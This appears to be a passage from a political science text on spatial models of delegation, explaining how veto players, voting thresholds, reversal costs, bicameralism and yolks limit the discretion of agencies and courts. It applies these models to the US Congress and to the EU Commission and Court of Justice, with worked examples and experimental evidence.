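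If the president sits at 63, the agency can go no higher than 63, since the president will sign a cut from any point above that. Callander and Krehbiel (2012), in *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World*, accordingly treat the veto pivot as whichever of the president and the two-thirds legislator is closer to the middle. If the president is closer to the middle than the filibuster pivots are, the filibuster sets both limits:

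| President's ideal point | Gridlock interval | What an agency that wants 90 gets |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 41 to 67 | 67 |
| 63 | 41 to 63 | 63 |
| 50 | 41 to 60 | 60 |
| 20 | 34 to 60 | 60 |

A president at 95 would protect the agency no better than one at 80, because both depend on the same 34 senators to sustain a veto. The interval remains even when the president is in the middle of the chamber, which fits Krehbiel's claim that gridlock is normal even when one party controls both Congress and the presidency. Under simple majority voting with no filibuster or veto, the agency would have only the gap from 50 to 51.

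Overreaching has the same drawback here as before. If the president is at 80 and the agency sets the rule at 75 instead of 67, Congress can lower it to just above 59. Magazinnik notes the same pattern in ordinary lawmaking, where a more extreme existing policy allows a bigger shift in the opposite direction.

With a second chamber, members must be counted there too. If a reversal needs several bodies to agree, the highest safe rule is the highest that any one of them would protect. If the overseers can choose between two routes to a reversal, the lower of the two limits applies. Suppose the House's majority pivot is at 45 and its upper two-thirds pivot is at 72, with the senators as before and the president at 80. An override needs two-thirds of both chambers, so rules up to 72 are safe from it. The other route needs the president's signature, so rules up to 80 are safe from that. Neither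 the House majority at 45 nor the 60 senators needed to end debate would protect a rule above 72. Congress can therefore reverse such a rule by override, and the highest rule the agency can safely set is 72.

The analyst should include only the votes that the procedure requires. The Senate passed its 2025 tariff resolutions with fewer than 60 votes, so the 60-vote pivot was irrelevant, but the two-thirds pivot mattered a great deal.

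The interval contains outcomes, and an outcome can change while the rule stays the same. A fee that an agency fixed in dollars, for example, falls in real terms as prices rise. Callander and Krehbiel call such changes drift and argue that drift gives legislators a reason to want an agency with some freedom. Suppose a statute produces an outcome of 50 today, but events will later push it to 40 or 60, and Congress will be too divided to correct it. A legislator who wants 50 may do better with an agency that keeps the outcome at 52 throughout. Legislators further from the middle may also prefer this, because they dislike large swings. But Callander and Krehbiel find that legislators usually don't remove the swings completely, since whoever controls the bill can use the prospect of drift to gain at the others' expense.

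### When reversal is costly

So far we have assumed that the overseers reverse a decision for any gain, however small. Tovey (1992), in *Dynamical Convergence in the Euclidean Spatial Model*, assumes instead that voters support a change only if it brings the outcome closer to them by more than a fixed distance. Tovey interprets this distance as friction, resistance to change or an advantage of incumbency. Bräuninger (2007) treats it as a cost of deciding, and starts from the observation that voting in experiments is more stable than models without such costs predict.

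Call the distance c, and suppose each overseer's loss equals its distance from the outcome. If all overseers must agree and each has to gain more than c, the agent's discretion widens to the range from x1 − c to xn + c. The highest overseer can gain at most c from lowering a rule of xn + c, so it refuses to act. If the rule is any higher, every overseer gains more than c from lowering it to xn, so they all agree. The same reasoning applies at the lower end.

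With overseers at 30 and 60 and a cost of 5, the regulator can choose anything from 25 to 65. With only the overseer at 30, it can choose anything from 25 to 35, so adding the second overseer still raises the highest safe rule by 30 points. For a vote with a threshold, the interval between the pivots also extends by c on each side. In the seven-government example, a cost of half a point widens the simple majority's single safe point to a range from 3.5 to 4.5.

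The cost of reversal also makes overstepping the limit worse for the regulator. When reversal is free, a regulator that sets 61 instead of 60 loses at most about one point compared with stopping at 60. With a cost of 5, a regulator that sets 66 instead of 65 gives the overseer at 60 just enough reason to act. That overseer will accept only something between 59 and 61, so the regulator loses at least four points compared with stopping at 65.

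If the overseers have different costs of acting, the agent can have more room than any one overseer's cost would suggest. Suppose acting costs five points for the overseer at 60 and fifteen points for the overseer at 30. If the regulator sets 68, both would like to replace it. The overseer at 60 will act only for a replacement between 57 and 63, and the overseer at 30 only for one below 53. No replacement satisfies both, so 68 stands. The regulator could go as high as 70, where the two ranges of acceptable replacements touch at 55 but do not overlap.

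These costs can be large in practice. Tsebelis and Garrett point out that governments have to spend time and money on a conference before they can amend the EU treaties, which gives the Court more latitude than unanimity alone would. Stancil argues in *Congressional silence and the statutory interpretation game* that earlier models of Congress and the Supreme Court left out the cost of drafting and passing a law to override a ruling. These costs matter especially for courts because Congress can't dismiss or suspend judges for interpreting a statute in ways it dislikes.

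Stancil gives two examples from 2009, when Democrats controlled both chambers and the presidency. In *Ashcroft v. Iqbal*, the Supreme Court made it harder for plaintiffs to get past the first stage of a civil lawsuit. In *NAMUDNO v. Holder*, it let a Texas utility district seek release from federal supervision under the Voting Rights Act. Both rulings were well known and very likely contrary to what that Congress wanted, yet it had overridden neither by January 2011. Cost is a plausible reason, but the filibuster could also have protected the rulings, so we can't infer how large c was from Congress's inaction. The examples do count against inferring, as courts sometimes do, that Congress agrees with a ruling it has left alone.

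The agent can sometimes raise the overseers' cost itself. *Strategic Instruments* (Tiller and Spiller 1999) models agencies that choose between making a general rule and deciding individual cases, and courts that choose between interpreting a statute and reviewing an agency's reasoning. Each method imposes different costs on the body that uses it and the body that reviews it, so an agency or court can shield its policy through its choice of method. If a more elaborate procedure raised the overseers' cost from 5 to 12, the regulator could set 72 instead of 65. If the procedure also took four points' worth of extra work, a regulator that wants 90 would use it, but one that wants 68 would not, because it would gain only three points. In *Decision Costs and the Strategic Design of Administrative Process and Judicial Review*, Spiller and Tiller (1997) argue that Congress can also act strategically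 by changing what decisions cost agencies and courts.

### When the agent gains nothing

An agent whose ideal point already lies in the interval gets its first choice, so it gains nothing from more discretion. If the Commission in the seven-government example wanted 4.5, it would get 4.5 under both the five-vote rule and unanimity.

A regulator whose preferred policy lies outside the interval gains only if the interval extends toward that policy. If a regulator that wants 90 faces overseers at 30 and 60, requiring the consent of another overseer at 10 would widen its discretion by 20 points, but it would still choose 60. If the additional overseer were at 80 instead, the regulator would choose 80. A regulator that wanted 70 would then get 70 and would not use the range between 70 and 80.

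The same change can therefore help one agency and do nothing for another. When the president in the Senate example moves from 50 to 20, the gridlock interval grows from 41–60 to 34–60. An agency that wants 90 still sets policy at 60, while an agency that wants 30 can now set it at 34 instead of 41.

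## Work it out for several issues and for overseers that vote

Agents usually decide more than one thing. Suppose the regulator sets both how strict a safety rule is and how large the fine is for breaking it, each on a scale from 0 to 100. An outcome is then a point on a plane, so (60, 20) means a strictness of 60 and a fine of 20. If every overseer must agree to a reversal, the agent's discretion is still the overseers' Pareto set. With Euclidean preferences, this set is the *convex hull* of their ideal points, which is the area enclosed by a string pulled tight around them. For two overseers it is the straight line between their ideal points, and for three it is usually a triangle.

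### Why the Pareto set is the convex hull

Suppose the agent's decision d lies outside the hull, and let h be the nearest point of the hull to d. Draw a line through h at right angles to the line from d to h. No part of the hull lies on d's side of this line, because otherwise the hull would contain a point closer to d than h is. Every ideal point p is therefore on the line or beyond it. In the triangle formed by d, h and p, the angle at h is at least a right angle, so the side from d to p is the longest. Every overseer's ideal point is thus closer to h than to d, so they all agree to replace d with h.

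Now suppose d lies inside the hull or on its edge, and someone proposes replacing it with e. The line that crosses the segment from d to e at its midpoint, at right angles, separates the points closer to d from the points closer to e. If no overseer were closer to d, all the ideal points would lie on this line or on e's side of it, and so would their hull. But the hull contains d, which is on the other side, so at least one overseer must be closer to d than to e and will refuse the change. The same proof works for three or more issues, with a plane in place of the dividing line.

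For example, take three overseers, A at (20, 20), B at (60, 20) and C at (40, 60), and a regulator that wants (90, 60). The regulator chooses (50, 40), the nearest point of the triangle, which is halfway between B and C. On a single issue, an agent that wants more than any overseer ends up at the highest overseer's ideal point, but here the regulator ends up with a compromise that is nobody's first choice.

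Working out the regulator's discretion separately for each issue can overstate it, because overseers can trade one issue for another. The overseers' ideal points run from 20 to 60 on both strictness and the fine. Taken one issue at a time, (60, 60) is safe, because B would refuse to make the rule less strict and C would refuse to lower the fine. But all three prefer (44, 52), which does both. B accepts a rule 16 points less strict than it wants in return for a lower fine, and C accepts a fine 8 points lower than it wants in return for a less strict rule.

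If the overseers could change only one issue at a time, every point in the square from 20 to 60 on each issue would be safe, including (60, 60). That square has twice the area of the triangle. Miller mentions germaneness rules, which can restrict proposals in this way. An agent that expects to face several overseers therefore benefits from a procedure that handles the issues separately.

The number of overseers also limits the shape of the hull. With two overseers and two issues, the agent can choose only points on a line, so it almost never gets exactly what it wants, even if its ideal point lies roughly between theirs. The agent can have some freedom in every direction only if there is at least one more overseer than issues.

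### When preferences are not Euclidean

Uneven preferences can change the Pareto set when there are two issues, even if each overseer's ideal point stays where it is, but they don't affect it when there is only one issue.

If every overseer minds a point of strictness twice as much as a point of the fine, the Pareto set is still the convex hull of their ideal points, because stretching the strictness scale makes everyone's preferences Euclidean again. This can fail if the overseers weigh the issues differently. If one at (20, 20) minds strictness twice as much as the fine, and one at (60, 60) minds the fine twice as much as strictness, the midpoint (40, 40) is no longer in the Pareto set. Both prefer (28, 52), which is closer to each overseer's ideal on the issue it cares about more. The Pareto set is now a curve that passes through (28, 52) and bends well away from the straight line between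 their ideal points.

An overseer might also judge an outcome by adding up its distance from the ideal on each issue, the way a pedestrian measures distance in a city laid out in blocks. Under such *city-block* preferences, the Pareto set of the overseers at (20, 20) and (60, 60) is the whole square with those points at opposite corners. The overseers' two distances add up to 80 at every point in the square, and no point gives a smaller total, so one overseer can gain only if the other loses. A regulator that wants (60, 20) therefore gets it, whereas it would have to settle for (40, 40) if the overseers had Euclidean preferences.

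Humphreys and Laver (2009), in *Spatial Models, Cognitive Metrics, and Majority Rule Equilibria*, argue that city-block preferences are more consistent with research on how people perceive differences than many of the smooth preferences that theorists usually assume. An analyst who draws the hull should therefore treat its edges as approximate.

### Why a single chamber usually protects nothing

So far each overseer has had one ideal point, but a legislative chamber has many members who want different things, which makes it a *collective veto player*. On a single issue, a chamber that decides by simple majority behaves much like its middle member. With two or more issues, it usually has no core, so in theory it can overturn any decision.

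To see why, suppose A, B and C are not three separate overseers but three members of one commission, and any two of them can reverse the regulator. The regulator chooses (50, 40), the point that was safe under unanimity. The members' distances from this outcome and two others are:

| Outcome | Distance from A | Distance from B | Distance from C | What a majority prefers to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
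| (50, 40) | 36.1 | 22.4 | 22.4 | A and B prefer (40, 20) |
| (40, 20) | 20.0 | 20.0 | 40.0 | A and C prefer (28, 36) |
| (28, 36) | 17.9 | 35.8 | 26.8 | B and C prefer (50, 40) |

The commission could repeat this cycle forever, and no other choice by the regulator would be safe either. A *median line* is a line with no more than half the members on either side. If a decision lies off a median line, the members on the line or on its far side form a majority that prefers the nearest point on the line. A safe decision must therefore lie on every median line. In the commission, the three sides of the triangle are median lines, and no point lies on all three.

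With an odd number of members, all the median lines meet at one point only if a member sits exactly there and the others balance in pairs on opposite sides of that member. Charles Plott found this condition in 1967. Real members would hardly ever satisfy it, and a small shift by one of them would usually break it. Richard McKelvey later showed that without a core, a series of majority votes can lead from any outcome to any other, even to one that every member dislikes.

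The agent can be safer than these results suggest, because they depend on the voting rule and the shape of preferences. If the commission's members have city-block preferences, (40, 20) is safe, since no two of them can both get closer to what they want. Humphreys and Laver show that the middle position on each issue can be stable in this way for any number of issues. A higher voting threshold also helps. Joseph Greenberg's theorem, which Miller sets out, guarantees a core if a reversal needs more than two-thirds of the votes on two issues, or more than three-quarters on three. A much lower threshold is often enough. In Miller's computer-generated examples with 435 members and two issues, a core exists once a reversal needs 230 votes, 12 more than a simple majority.

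### Two chambers and a veto

Two chambers and an executive veto tend to create a core, even where a single chamber would have none. Hammond and Miller found that the power to override the veto works against this, but that the chambers and the veto together would probably still produce stable outcomes.

A legislature of six members is enough to show how this works:

| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
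| Wants a high fine | (20, 80) | (80, 70) |
| Wants a medium fine | (30, 50) | (70, 50) |
| Wants a low fine | (20, 20) | (80, 20) |

If all six sit in one chamber and need four votes to reverse the regulator, there is no core. Suppose the regulator chooses (70, 50). The three House members and the senator who wants a low fine all prefer (60, 40), and their four votes are enough to adopt it.

If a reversal instead needs two of the three votes in each chamber, the same four members fail because they have only one vote in the Senate. The regulator can now safely choose any point on the line from (30, 50) to (70, 50). At least two House members oppose any move from there towards a stricter rule, and at least two senators oppose any move towards a laxer one. Changing only the fine fails in both chambers. No point off this line is safe, because a majority in each chamber would rather bring the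 fine back to 50.

If a president at (50, 90) must also consent, the regulator's discretion grows from the line to the triangle with corners at (30, 50), (70, 50) and (50, 90).

Suppose two-thirds of each chamber can override the president. In a chamber of three, that is two votes, the same number needed to pass a bill. The president's veto therefore no longer widens the regulator's room to act, which shrinks back to the line. If an override needed all three members of each chamber, it would remove only about a seventh of the triangle, near the president's ideal point. In a large chamber, a two-thirds majority is harder to assemble than a simple majority but much easier than unanimity, so the effect of an override should lie between these two cases.

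The layout also shows that two chambers need to differ from each other in a consistent way to create a core. Here, the House members all want a fairly lax rule and the senators all want a strict one. Humphreys (2007), in *Existence of a multicameral core*, proves that a core may exist for any number of issues if there are at least as many chambers as issues, members of the same chamber agree enough with each other, and the chambers disagree enough. But with two to four chambers and more issues than chambers, there is no core unless the members' ideal points happen to line up exactly.

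Two chambers alone therefore can't be relied on to protect a decision that involves three issues. But if a single person has an absolute veto over reversal, a decision at that person's ideal point is always safe, however many issues there are, because any change would be worse for that person.

### Testing the bicameral core in the laboratory

This is hard to test on real legislatures because nobody can observe exactly what each member wants. In a laboratory, researchers can set participants' preferences by paying them according to the outcome. Miller, Hammond and Kile (1996), in *Bicameralism and the Core*, did this with groups of six people divided into two chambers. (This is Gary Miller, who also wrote the 1987 paper with Hammond, not the Nicholas Miller cited above.) Each group chose among five options, A to E, which were worth different amounts to different members. The researchers changed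 which option was the core by changing who sat in which chamber.

In seven groups the division made A the core, and six of them chose A. In eleven it made D the core, and nine of them chose D. The core predicted the outcome in 15 of these 18 groups, and the association between the division and the choice was statistically significant at the 0.005 level.

The experiment had no comparison groups without a core, so it could not show that two chambers are more stable than one. Participants also chose among five options, which is much easier than searching a whole plane. Bottom, Eavey and colleagues (2000) addressed both problems in a larger experiment, reported in *The Institutional Effect on Majority Rule Instability*.

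The experiment had 240 students in 40 groups of six. Each group could choose any point on a plane, and every group had the same set of ideal points, one for each member. Ten groups voted as a single chamber with no core, and the other 30 had two chambers. The division created a core in 20 of these but not in the other ten. Members could talk freely but could not reveal how much money an outcome was worth to them or agree to share the money afterwards. If a group changed nothing, it got the outcome (100, 20).

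| Arrangement | Middle of the core | Average outcome | Spread on the horizontal issue (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two chambers, first division with a core | (130, 53) | (119, 56) | 17 |
| Two chambers, second division with a core | (74, 65) | (88, 63) | 13 |
| Two chambers, no core | none | (85, 64) | 29 |
| One chamber, no core | none | (103, 58) | 40 |

The outcomes varied much less when there was a core, and they moved when the core moved. Having two chambers did not by itself prevent cycling. One group with two chambers and no core completed a voting cycle twice in six successful votes. Members' earnings also depended heavily on who shared their chamber. One member averaged $10.81 when sharing a chamber with a close ally, but $1.42 when the two were in different chambers.

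However, groups did not always end up at the core. One group adopted a proposal close to it, but the two members who did worst under this proposal appealed for fairness, and the group reversed its decision. One of the members who switched gave up 85 cents by doing so. Bottom and colleagues also found that some groups missed the core because members bargained too aggressively to discover what they could agree on.

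The experiments give indirect evidence about an agent under review. The groups started away from the core and had to find their own way to it. No agent moved first and placed its decision in the core, so the experiments don't directly show that overseers would leave such a decision alone.

### Replacing each chamber with a central point

Working out the core exactly takes a lot of information when chambers have hundreds of members, so Tsebelis treats each chamber as if it were one person at a central point. That point is the center of the chamber's *yolk*, the smallest circle that touches every median line. In a chamber of three, the yolk is the largest circle that fits inside the triangle of ideal points.

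The radius of the yolk, r, limits how wrong the shortcut can be. Suppose the agent's decision is at distance d from the centre of the yolk. If the chamber were one person at the centre, it would accept only replacements less than d from the centre. A real majority may accept something further away, but never further than d + 2r from the centre.

To prove this, suppose a majority prefers a replacement to the decision. Draw the line halfway between the two, as in the earlier proof. The majority is on the replacement's side, so some median line parallel to the halfway line either lies on that side or coincides with the halfway line. The centre of the yolk is at most r from this median line, so it is at most r beyond the halfway line on the decision's side. Since the decision and the replacement are mirror images in the halfway line, the replacement can be at most 2r further from the centre than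 the decision.

In the legislature of six, the House's yolk has its centre at about (25, 50) and the Senate's at about (75, 50), each with a radius of just under 5. With the president at (50, 90) and no override, the shortcut gives the regulator a triangle with corners at the two centres and the president's position. The real triangle is a little narrower, with its lower corners at 30 and 70 horizontally instead of about 25 and 75.

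Suppose the regulator relies on the shortcut and chooses (71, 52). If the Senate were one person at its central point, it would refuse to replace this with (69, 51), which is further from that point. But the senators who want medium fines and those who want low fines all prefer (69, 51), and together they are a majority. The House and the president prefer it too, so the overseers overrule the regulator, though they move the policy only about two points.

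This is why small reversals are possible inside the triangle of central points. One person at the Senate's centre would refuse every change that moves the outcome further from that centre, but different majorities of senators can accept some of them. If the yolk is small, the limit of 2r keeps each such move small. Several small moves could still add up, although each one would take time and effort.

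Tsebelis applies the same reasoning to American health policy in the 1990s. If the existing policy lay inside the triangle formed by the president and the central points of the House and Senate, that would explain why President Clinton's ambitious plan failed while smaller changes later passed. Tsebelis does not measure any of these positions, so the example illustrates the argument but gives little evidence for it.

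If reversal takes effort, even a single chamber can have a core. Tovey shows that one exists if members support a change only when it brings the outcome closer to them by more than the radius of the yolk. That radius is about 12 in the three-member commission, so reversal would have to take substantial effort there, but a little effort may be enough in a large chamber.

### How small the yolk is

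The shortcut works well only if the yolk is small. Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Centripetal forces in spatial voting*, argue that it should be small under many plausible conditions. In the simulations that Miller reports, the yolk shrinks as the number of members grows. With several hundred members, its radius is about a quarter of what it is in most small groups, so a chamber of that size acts almost like one person.

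The main exception is a polarised chamber. Miller gives an example with 435 members in two separate clusters of 218 and 217, and notes that this closely resembles the modern US House. The yolk is then much larger and sits against the inner edge of the majority's cluster, rather than in the gap between the parties. If one member of the majority moves to the other cluster, the yolk jumps across the gap. An agent that relies on the House's central point could therefore lose much of its protection, or gain a lot more, because of a single seat.

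Humphreys offers a more cautious method for three voting bodies and two issues. It uses three lines, each separating one body's yolk from the other two. If the yolks are far enough apart, the lines can enclose a triangle between them, and every decision inside that triangle is safe. No decision outside the convex hull of the three yolks is safe. An agent that wants to avoid even small reversals should stay inside the triangle, while one that can tolerate some risk might go beyond it.

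## Predict the effect of adding, removing or moving an overseer

If every overseer must agree to reverse an agent's decision, adding another overseer whose agreement is required cannot shrink the agent's discretion. If a decision was safe from reversal before, any change to it would have hurt at least one of the original overseers. That overseer can still veto the change, so the decision is still safe. This holds for any number of issues and any shape of preferences. For the same reason, removing an overseer cannot widen the agent's discretion.

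The new overseer makes no difference if its ideal point lies in the Pareto set of the others. To prove this absorption rule, suppose all the other overseers prefer some replacement e to the agent's decision d. With Euclidean preferences, their ideal points are all on e's side of the line halfway between d and e, and so is their convex hull. The new overseer's ideal point is in that hull, so it prefers e too. It therefore never blocks a change that the others would all accept, and gives no extra protection to an agent that overreaches. Tsebelis gives the same proof by contradiction.

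If an overseer's ideal point moves to another point inside the existing Pareto set, the new set fits within the old one, because all the ideal points still lie there. The agent's discretion narrows if the overseer was alone at a corner of the old set, and otherwise stays the same. If the ideal point instead moves outside the old set, some outcomes can become safe from being overturned while others stop being safe.

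### One example with four overseers

Suppose there are two issues, both measured from the first overseer's ideal point, which is therefore (0, 0). The second overseer is at (6, 0), and the agent wants (6, 6). The overseers then change as follows:

| Change | Area of the Pareto set | What the agent chooses | Distance from what it wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two overseers, at (0, 0) and (6, 0) | 0 (a line) | (6, 0) | 6 |
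| A third joins at (0, 6) | 18 | (3, 3) | 4.24 |
| A fourth joins at (2, 2) | 18 | (3, 3) | 4.24 |
| The third moves to (0, 3) | 9 | (3.6, 1.2) | 5.37 |
| The third leaves | 6 | (3.6, 1.2) | 5.37 |

The third overseer helps the agent even though it is no closer to the agent than the second. Either of them acting alone would leave the agent 6 away from what it wants. When both must agree to any change, the agent can choose a point halfway between them, and they can't agree on how to move it.

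The fourth overseer adds nothing when it joins, but it matters once the third has left, because without the fourth the agent would be back at (6, 0). An overseer that looks redundant can still protect the agent against later changes among the others.

The area of the Pareto set is a poor guide to what the agent gains. If the third overseer moved from (0, 6) to (6, 6), the area would still be 18, but the agent would get exactly what it wants. An agent at (3, −3) gains nothing from any of these changes. It always chooses (3, 0), which is 3 away, because all the additional room is on the other side of the line.

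An agent's room to act therefore depends on how far apart the overseers are and in which direction, and we can predict little from their number alone. Adding a hundred overseers inside the triangle would change nothing, while just two, at (0, 0) and (6, 6), would be enough to give the first agent its ideal outcome.

The number of overseers is a rough guide to their spread even if we know nothing about their positions. If positions on a single issue were random between 0 and 100, the average distance between the two outermost overseers would be about 33 points with two overseers, 67 with five and 88 with fifteen. Each additional overseer adds less to this distance than the one before.

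The absorption rule also depends on listing the right issues. Suppose there is a third issue, on which the first three overseers all want 0 and the fourth wants 3. The fourth overseer is then outside the triangle, and the Pareto set becomes a solid pyramid. Ganghof's example of the German constitutional court shows how easily an analyst can miss a relevant issue.

### Under a majority rule, more overseers can mean less discretion

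If a reversal doesn't need unanimity, adding overseers can narrow the agent's discretion. Take the seven governments at 1 to 7 again, with five votes needed for a new law, so that outcomes from 3 to 5 are safe. Now seven more governments join, and a new law needs ten votes out of fourteen, which is the same proportion:

| Where the seven new governments are | Safe outcomes |
|---|---|
| One at each of the existing positions | 3 to 5 |
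| All at 4 | 4 only |
| Four at 1 and three at 7 | 1 to 6 |

Doubling the number of governments has no effect if the newcomers resemble the old members. Newcomers in the middle remove the agent's discretion, and newcomers at the ends widen it. But under unanimity, outcomes from 1 to 7 would be safe in all three cases.

### Three periods in the European Union

Tsebelis and Garrett use this reasoning to explain how much freedom the European Commission and the Court of Justice have had since 1958. They divide the EU's history up to 1999 into three periods, according to who had to agree to a new law.

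In the first period, every government had a veto. The Treaty of Rome had provided for qualified majority voting from 1966, but a political agreement, the Luxembourg compromise, kept unanimity as the norm for another twenty years. Tsebelis and Garrett argue that the Court used the resulting freedom to become the main force behind European integration, while the Commission had few laws to carry out.

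The second period began in 1987, when the Single European Act brought qualified majority voting into regular use and created the cooperation procedure. Under this procedure, a law could pass with the agreement of the Commission, the European Parliament and a qualified majority of governments, or with the unanimous agreement of the governments alone. A Court or Commission decision was safe only if neither route could be used to overturn it, so discretion could not be wider than under unanimity alone. Tsebelis and Garrett predict that the Court had less room to interpret ordinary laws in this period. The Commission had less room under each law, but it had many more laws to carry out.

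In the third period, the Parliament became the governments' equal. Under the codecision procedure, which the Maastricht Treaty introduced and the Amsterdam Treaty revised in 1999, a new law needs both a qualified majority of governments and a majority in the Parliament. Even unanimous governments can't pass a law without the Parliament. Tsebelis and Garrett expect this to widen the discretion of both the Commission and the Court, and they compare the overall pattern to a concertina. (They are inconsistent about the Maastricht version. Their model gives it the same core as the Amsterdam version, but their summary describes it as shrinking the core further.)

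The prediction for the third period depends on the governments and the Parliament continuing to disagree. Crombez and Hix (2015), in *Legislative activity and gridlock in the European Union*, likewise predict a smaller gridlock interval when the pivotal actors are closer together.

None of these changes affected the Court's freedom to interpret the treaties themselves, because amending them took unanimity in all three periods.

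### Whether the Court should have lost ground after 1987

A single-issue version of the argument shows a problem with the second prediction. It has the original seven governments, with the Parliament at 9 and both the Commission and the Court at 10, since Tsebelis and Garrett expect the Commission and the Parliament to favor more integration than the governments do.

| Who must agree to a new law | Safe outcomes | What the Court gets |
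|---|---|---|
| All seven governments | 1 to 7 | 7 |
| Five governments, the Commission and the Parliament; or all seven governments | 3 to 7 | 7 |
| Five governments and the Parliament | 3 to 9 | 9 |

The range narrows and then widens again, as predicted. But the Court gets 7 both before and after 1987, because only outcomes below 3 stop being safe, and a court that wants more integration would never choose those. If the Court chooses 7, the Commission won't support a law to reduce integration, and the government at 7 won't join the others in bypassing the Commission.

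The Court's outcome falls from 7 to 5 only in Tsebelis and Garrett's simpler model, in which the governments legislate alone. Which model is more accurate depends on how far the Commission could resist the governments. The Commission had to make a proposal when the governments asked for one, but under the cooperation procedure they needed unanimity to amend it. If they could still get the proposal they wanted, the limit would have been between 5 and 7. With two issues, the Court could lose some ground even with the Commission's protection, but never more than if the governments legislated alone.

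The result of 9 under codecision is also too high, because the governments could still bring the outcome down to 7 by unanimously amending the treaties. They overrode the Court by treaty once, when they attached a protocol to the Maastricht Treaty after the Court's *Barber* ruling on pensions. Tsebelis and Garrett take this as evidence that the Court sometimes misjudges how governments will react.

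### Evidence from the three periods

Some evidence supports the predicted decline of the Court. Tsebelis and Garrett cite the legal scholar Joseph Weiler, who argued that the Court advanced integration while the governments were deadlocked, and that the governments took over after the Single European Act. In *The Politics of European Federalism* (2007, first published in 1996), Bednar, Ferejohn and Garrett examined how the act and the Maastricht Treaty changed relations among the EU's institutions. According to Tsebelis, they found that the Court became less activist after qualified majority voting began.

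This finding matches the predicted direction, but comparing one court before and after 1987 can't isolate the effect of the voting rule. Within about five years, the governments passed hundreds of laws to complete the single market, so they were settling questions they had previously left to the Court. That alone might have made the Court less active, even if its rulings were as safe as before.

The prediction for the Commission is harder to test. Tsebelis and Garrett acknowledge that few scholars think its administrative power declined after 1987, and they attribute this to the growing number of laws it had to carry out. That may be correct, but then either a rise or a fall in the Commission's overall influence would fit the theory. A test would have to measure how much room the Commission had to act under each law.

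The evidence is better for the argument that approval and reversal had opposite effects on the Commission. Codecision should have given it more freedom in carrying out laws but less influence over their content, since the governments and the Parliament could now agree without it. Tsebelis and Garrett report a study of more than 5,000 amendments that the Parliament proposed between 1989 and 1994. The final law followed the Commission's opinion on an amendment 85 per cent of the time under the cooperation procedure, but only 70 per cent under the first version of codecision. These figures support the argument about approval, but they don't show whether the Commission gained any freedom in carrying out laws.

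Stone Sweet and Sandholtz, in *A Comment on Tsebelis and Garrett*, agree that the Court has fairly wide discretion when governments must be unanimous to correct it, and say that their own project had already made this point. But they object that Tsebelis and Garrett offer no data and leave out private litigants and national judges, who supply most of the Court's cases. Leaving them out seems less serious for the argument about discretion, because they affect which questions reach the Court rather than whether governments can overturn its rulings.

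Stone Sweet and Sandholtz's other main objection is stronger. They say that in some areas the Court has systematically based the substance of ordinary laws on the treaties, where a qualified majority can't change it. If so, the move to qualified majority voting reduced the Court's room to act less than the model implies. Tsebelis and Garrett discuss attempts of this kind, over indirect taxes in the 1960s and later over immigration, but they think the Court generally avoids areas that governments regard as central to their sovereignty.

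The most direct test concerns the European Commission. *Legislative Gridlock and Bureaucratic Politics in the European Union* (Junge, König and Luig, 2015) compared the estimated risk of legislative gridlock with all the EU's laws and implementing measures from 1983 to 2009. It found that bureaucratic activity expands when gridlock becomes more likely and legislators are less able to overrule the measures. By contrast, *Institutional constraints, legislative activism and policy change* (Citi and Justesen) found that the Commission proposed more laws when gridlock eased, based on eight policy areas between 1984 and 2012.

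These results suggest that the Commission relies more on its existing powers when new laws are hard to pass and more on legislation when they are easier to pass. This fits the theory better than a general rise or fall in activism would. But the number of measures doesn't show how far the Commission moved policy toward what it wanted. The Commission may also issue more measures simply because deadlocked legislators leave more gaps to fill.

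### What enlargement should have done

The EU grew from 15 members to 25 in 2004. Hertz and Leuffen (2009), in *Gridlock after Enlargement?*, note that most theories of collective choice predict that larger groups decide less efficiently. If enlargement made laws harder to pass, it should also have given the Commission and the Court more discretion.

Where the governments still need unanimity, new members can't have reduced the agent's discretion. But the new members helped a court that wants more integration only if at least one of them wanted more integration than every existing member. Likewise, if the United Kingdom was the government that wanted the least integration, its departure narrowed the Court's discretion without leaving the Court worse off.

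Tsebelis and Garrett expected eastern enlargement to make the governments' preferences more diverse, but thought the entry of Austria, Finland and Sweden in 1995 had made them less diverse on many issues. The entry of those three countries could have narrowed the Court's discretion only where a qualified majority was enough. Under unanimity, it could only have widened that discretion or left it unchanged.

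For ordinary laws, the voting rule changed along with the membership. The Treaty of Nice, which prepared the EU for enlargement, required a qualified majority of weighted votes, a majority of governments and, if any government asked for it, 62 per cent of the population. Tsebelis and Yataganas (2002), in *Veto Players and Decision-making in the EU After Nice*, attribute this triple requirement to the enlargement, which made the three criteria diverge for the first time. Different governments preferred different criteria, so they adopted all three.

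Tsebelis (2005), in *The European Convention and the Rome and Brussels IGCs*, estimated the effect by counting how many of the possible coalitions of governments could pass a law:

| Membership and rule | Share of coalitions able to pass a law |
|---|---|
| 15 members, before Nice | 7.8% |
| 25 members, Nice rules | 3.6% |
| 25 members, the European Convention's proposal of 2003 | 22.5% |
| 25 members, the constitution that governments agreed in 2004 | 10.1% |

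Tsebelis concluded that the Nice Treaty's voting rules would make laws much harder to pass and shift power to judges and officials. The Lisbon Treaty later adopted largely the same voting rules as the proposed EU constitution, which never took effect.

The count ignores the governments' preferences, as Tsebelis acknowledges, so it can be misleading. In the earlier example, seven governments become fourteen, with one newcomer at each existing position. The share of coalitions able to pass a law falls from 23 to 9 per cent, yet the safe outcomes still run from 3 to 5.

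Drüner (2007), in *Between Chaos and Sclerosis*, used experts' estimates of what governments wanted on 62 proposals from before the 2004 enlargement. On average, the outcomes that the governments could not overturn made up 35 per cent of the range of possible outcomes. The figure would have been 20 per cent if a qualified majority had always been enough. Drüner also examined the positions of 25 governments on nine lines of conflict. The results suggested that enlargement would increase gridlock under the Nice rules, because preferences were more diverse and the voting threshold was higher, but that the Lisbon rules would ease it.

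These results are more informative than a count of coalitions, but measured cores are only a rough guide to what governments do. In Drüner's pre-enlargement data, policy changed less where the core was larger, but the size of the core explained only 16 per cent of the variation.

Little evidence suggests that eastern enlargement caused the deadlock many people expected. It may have added a new line of conflict among governments, but only in a small share of negotiations, in fields such as the environment. König and Junge (2009), in *Why Don't Veto Players Use Their Power?*, observe that governments still decided mostly by consensus and rarely rejected the Commission's proposals, even after enlargement added veto players. Governments with a veto usually supported proposals even when their positions were closer to the existing policy.

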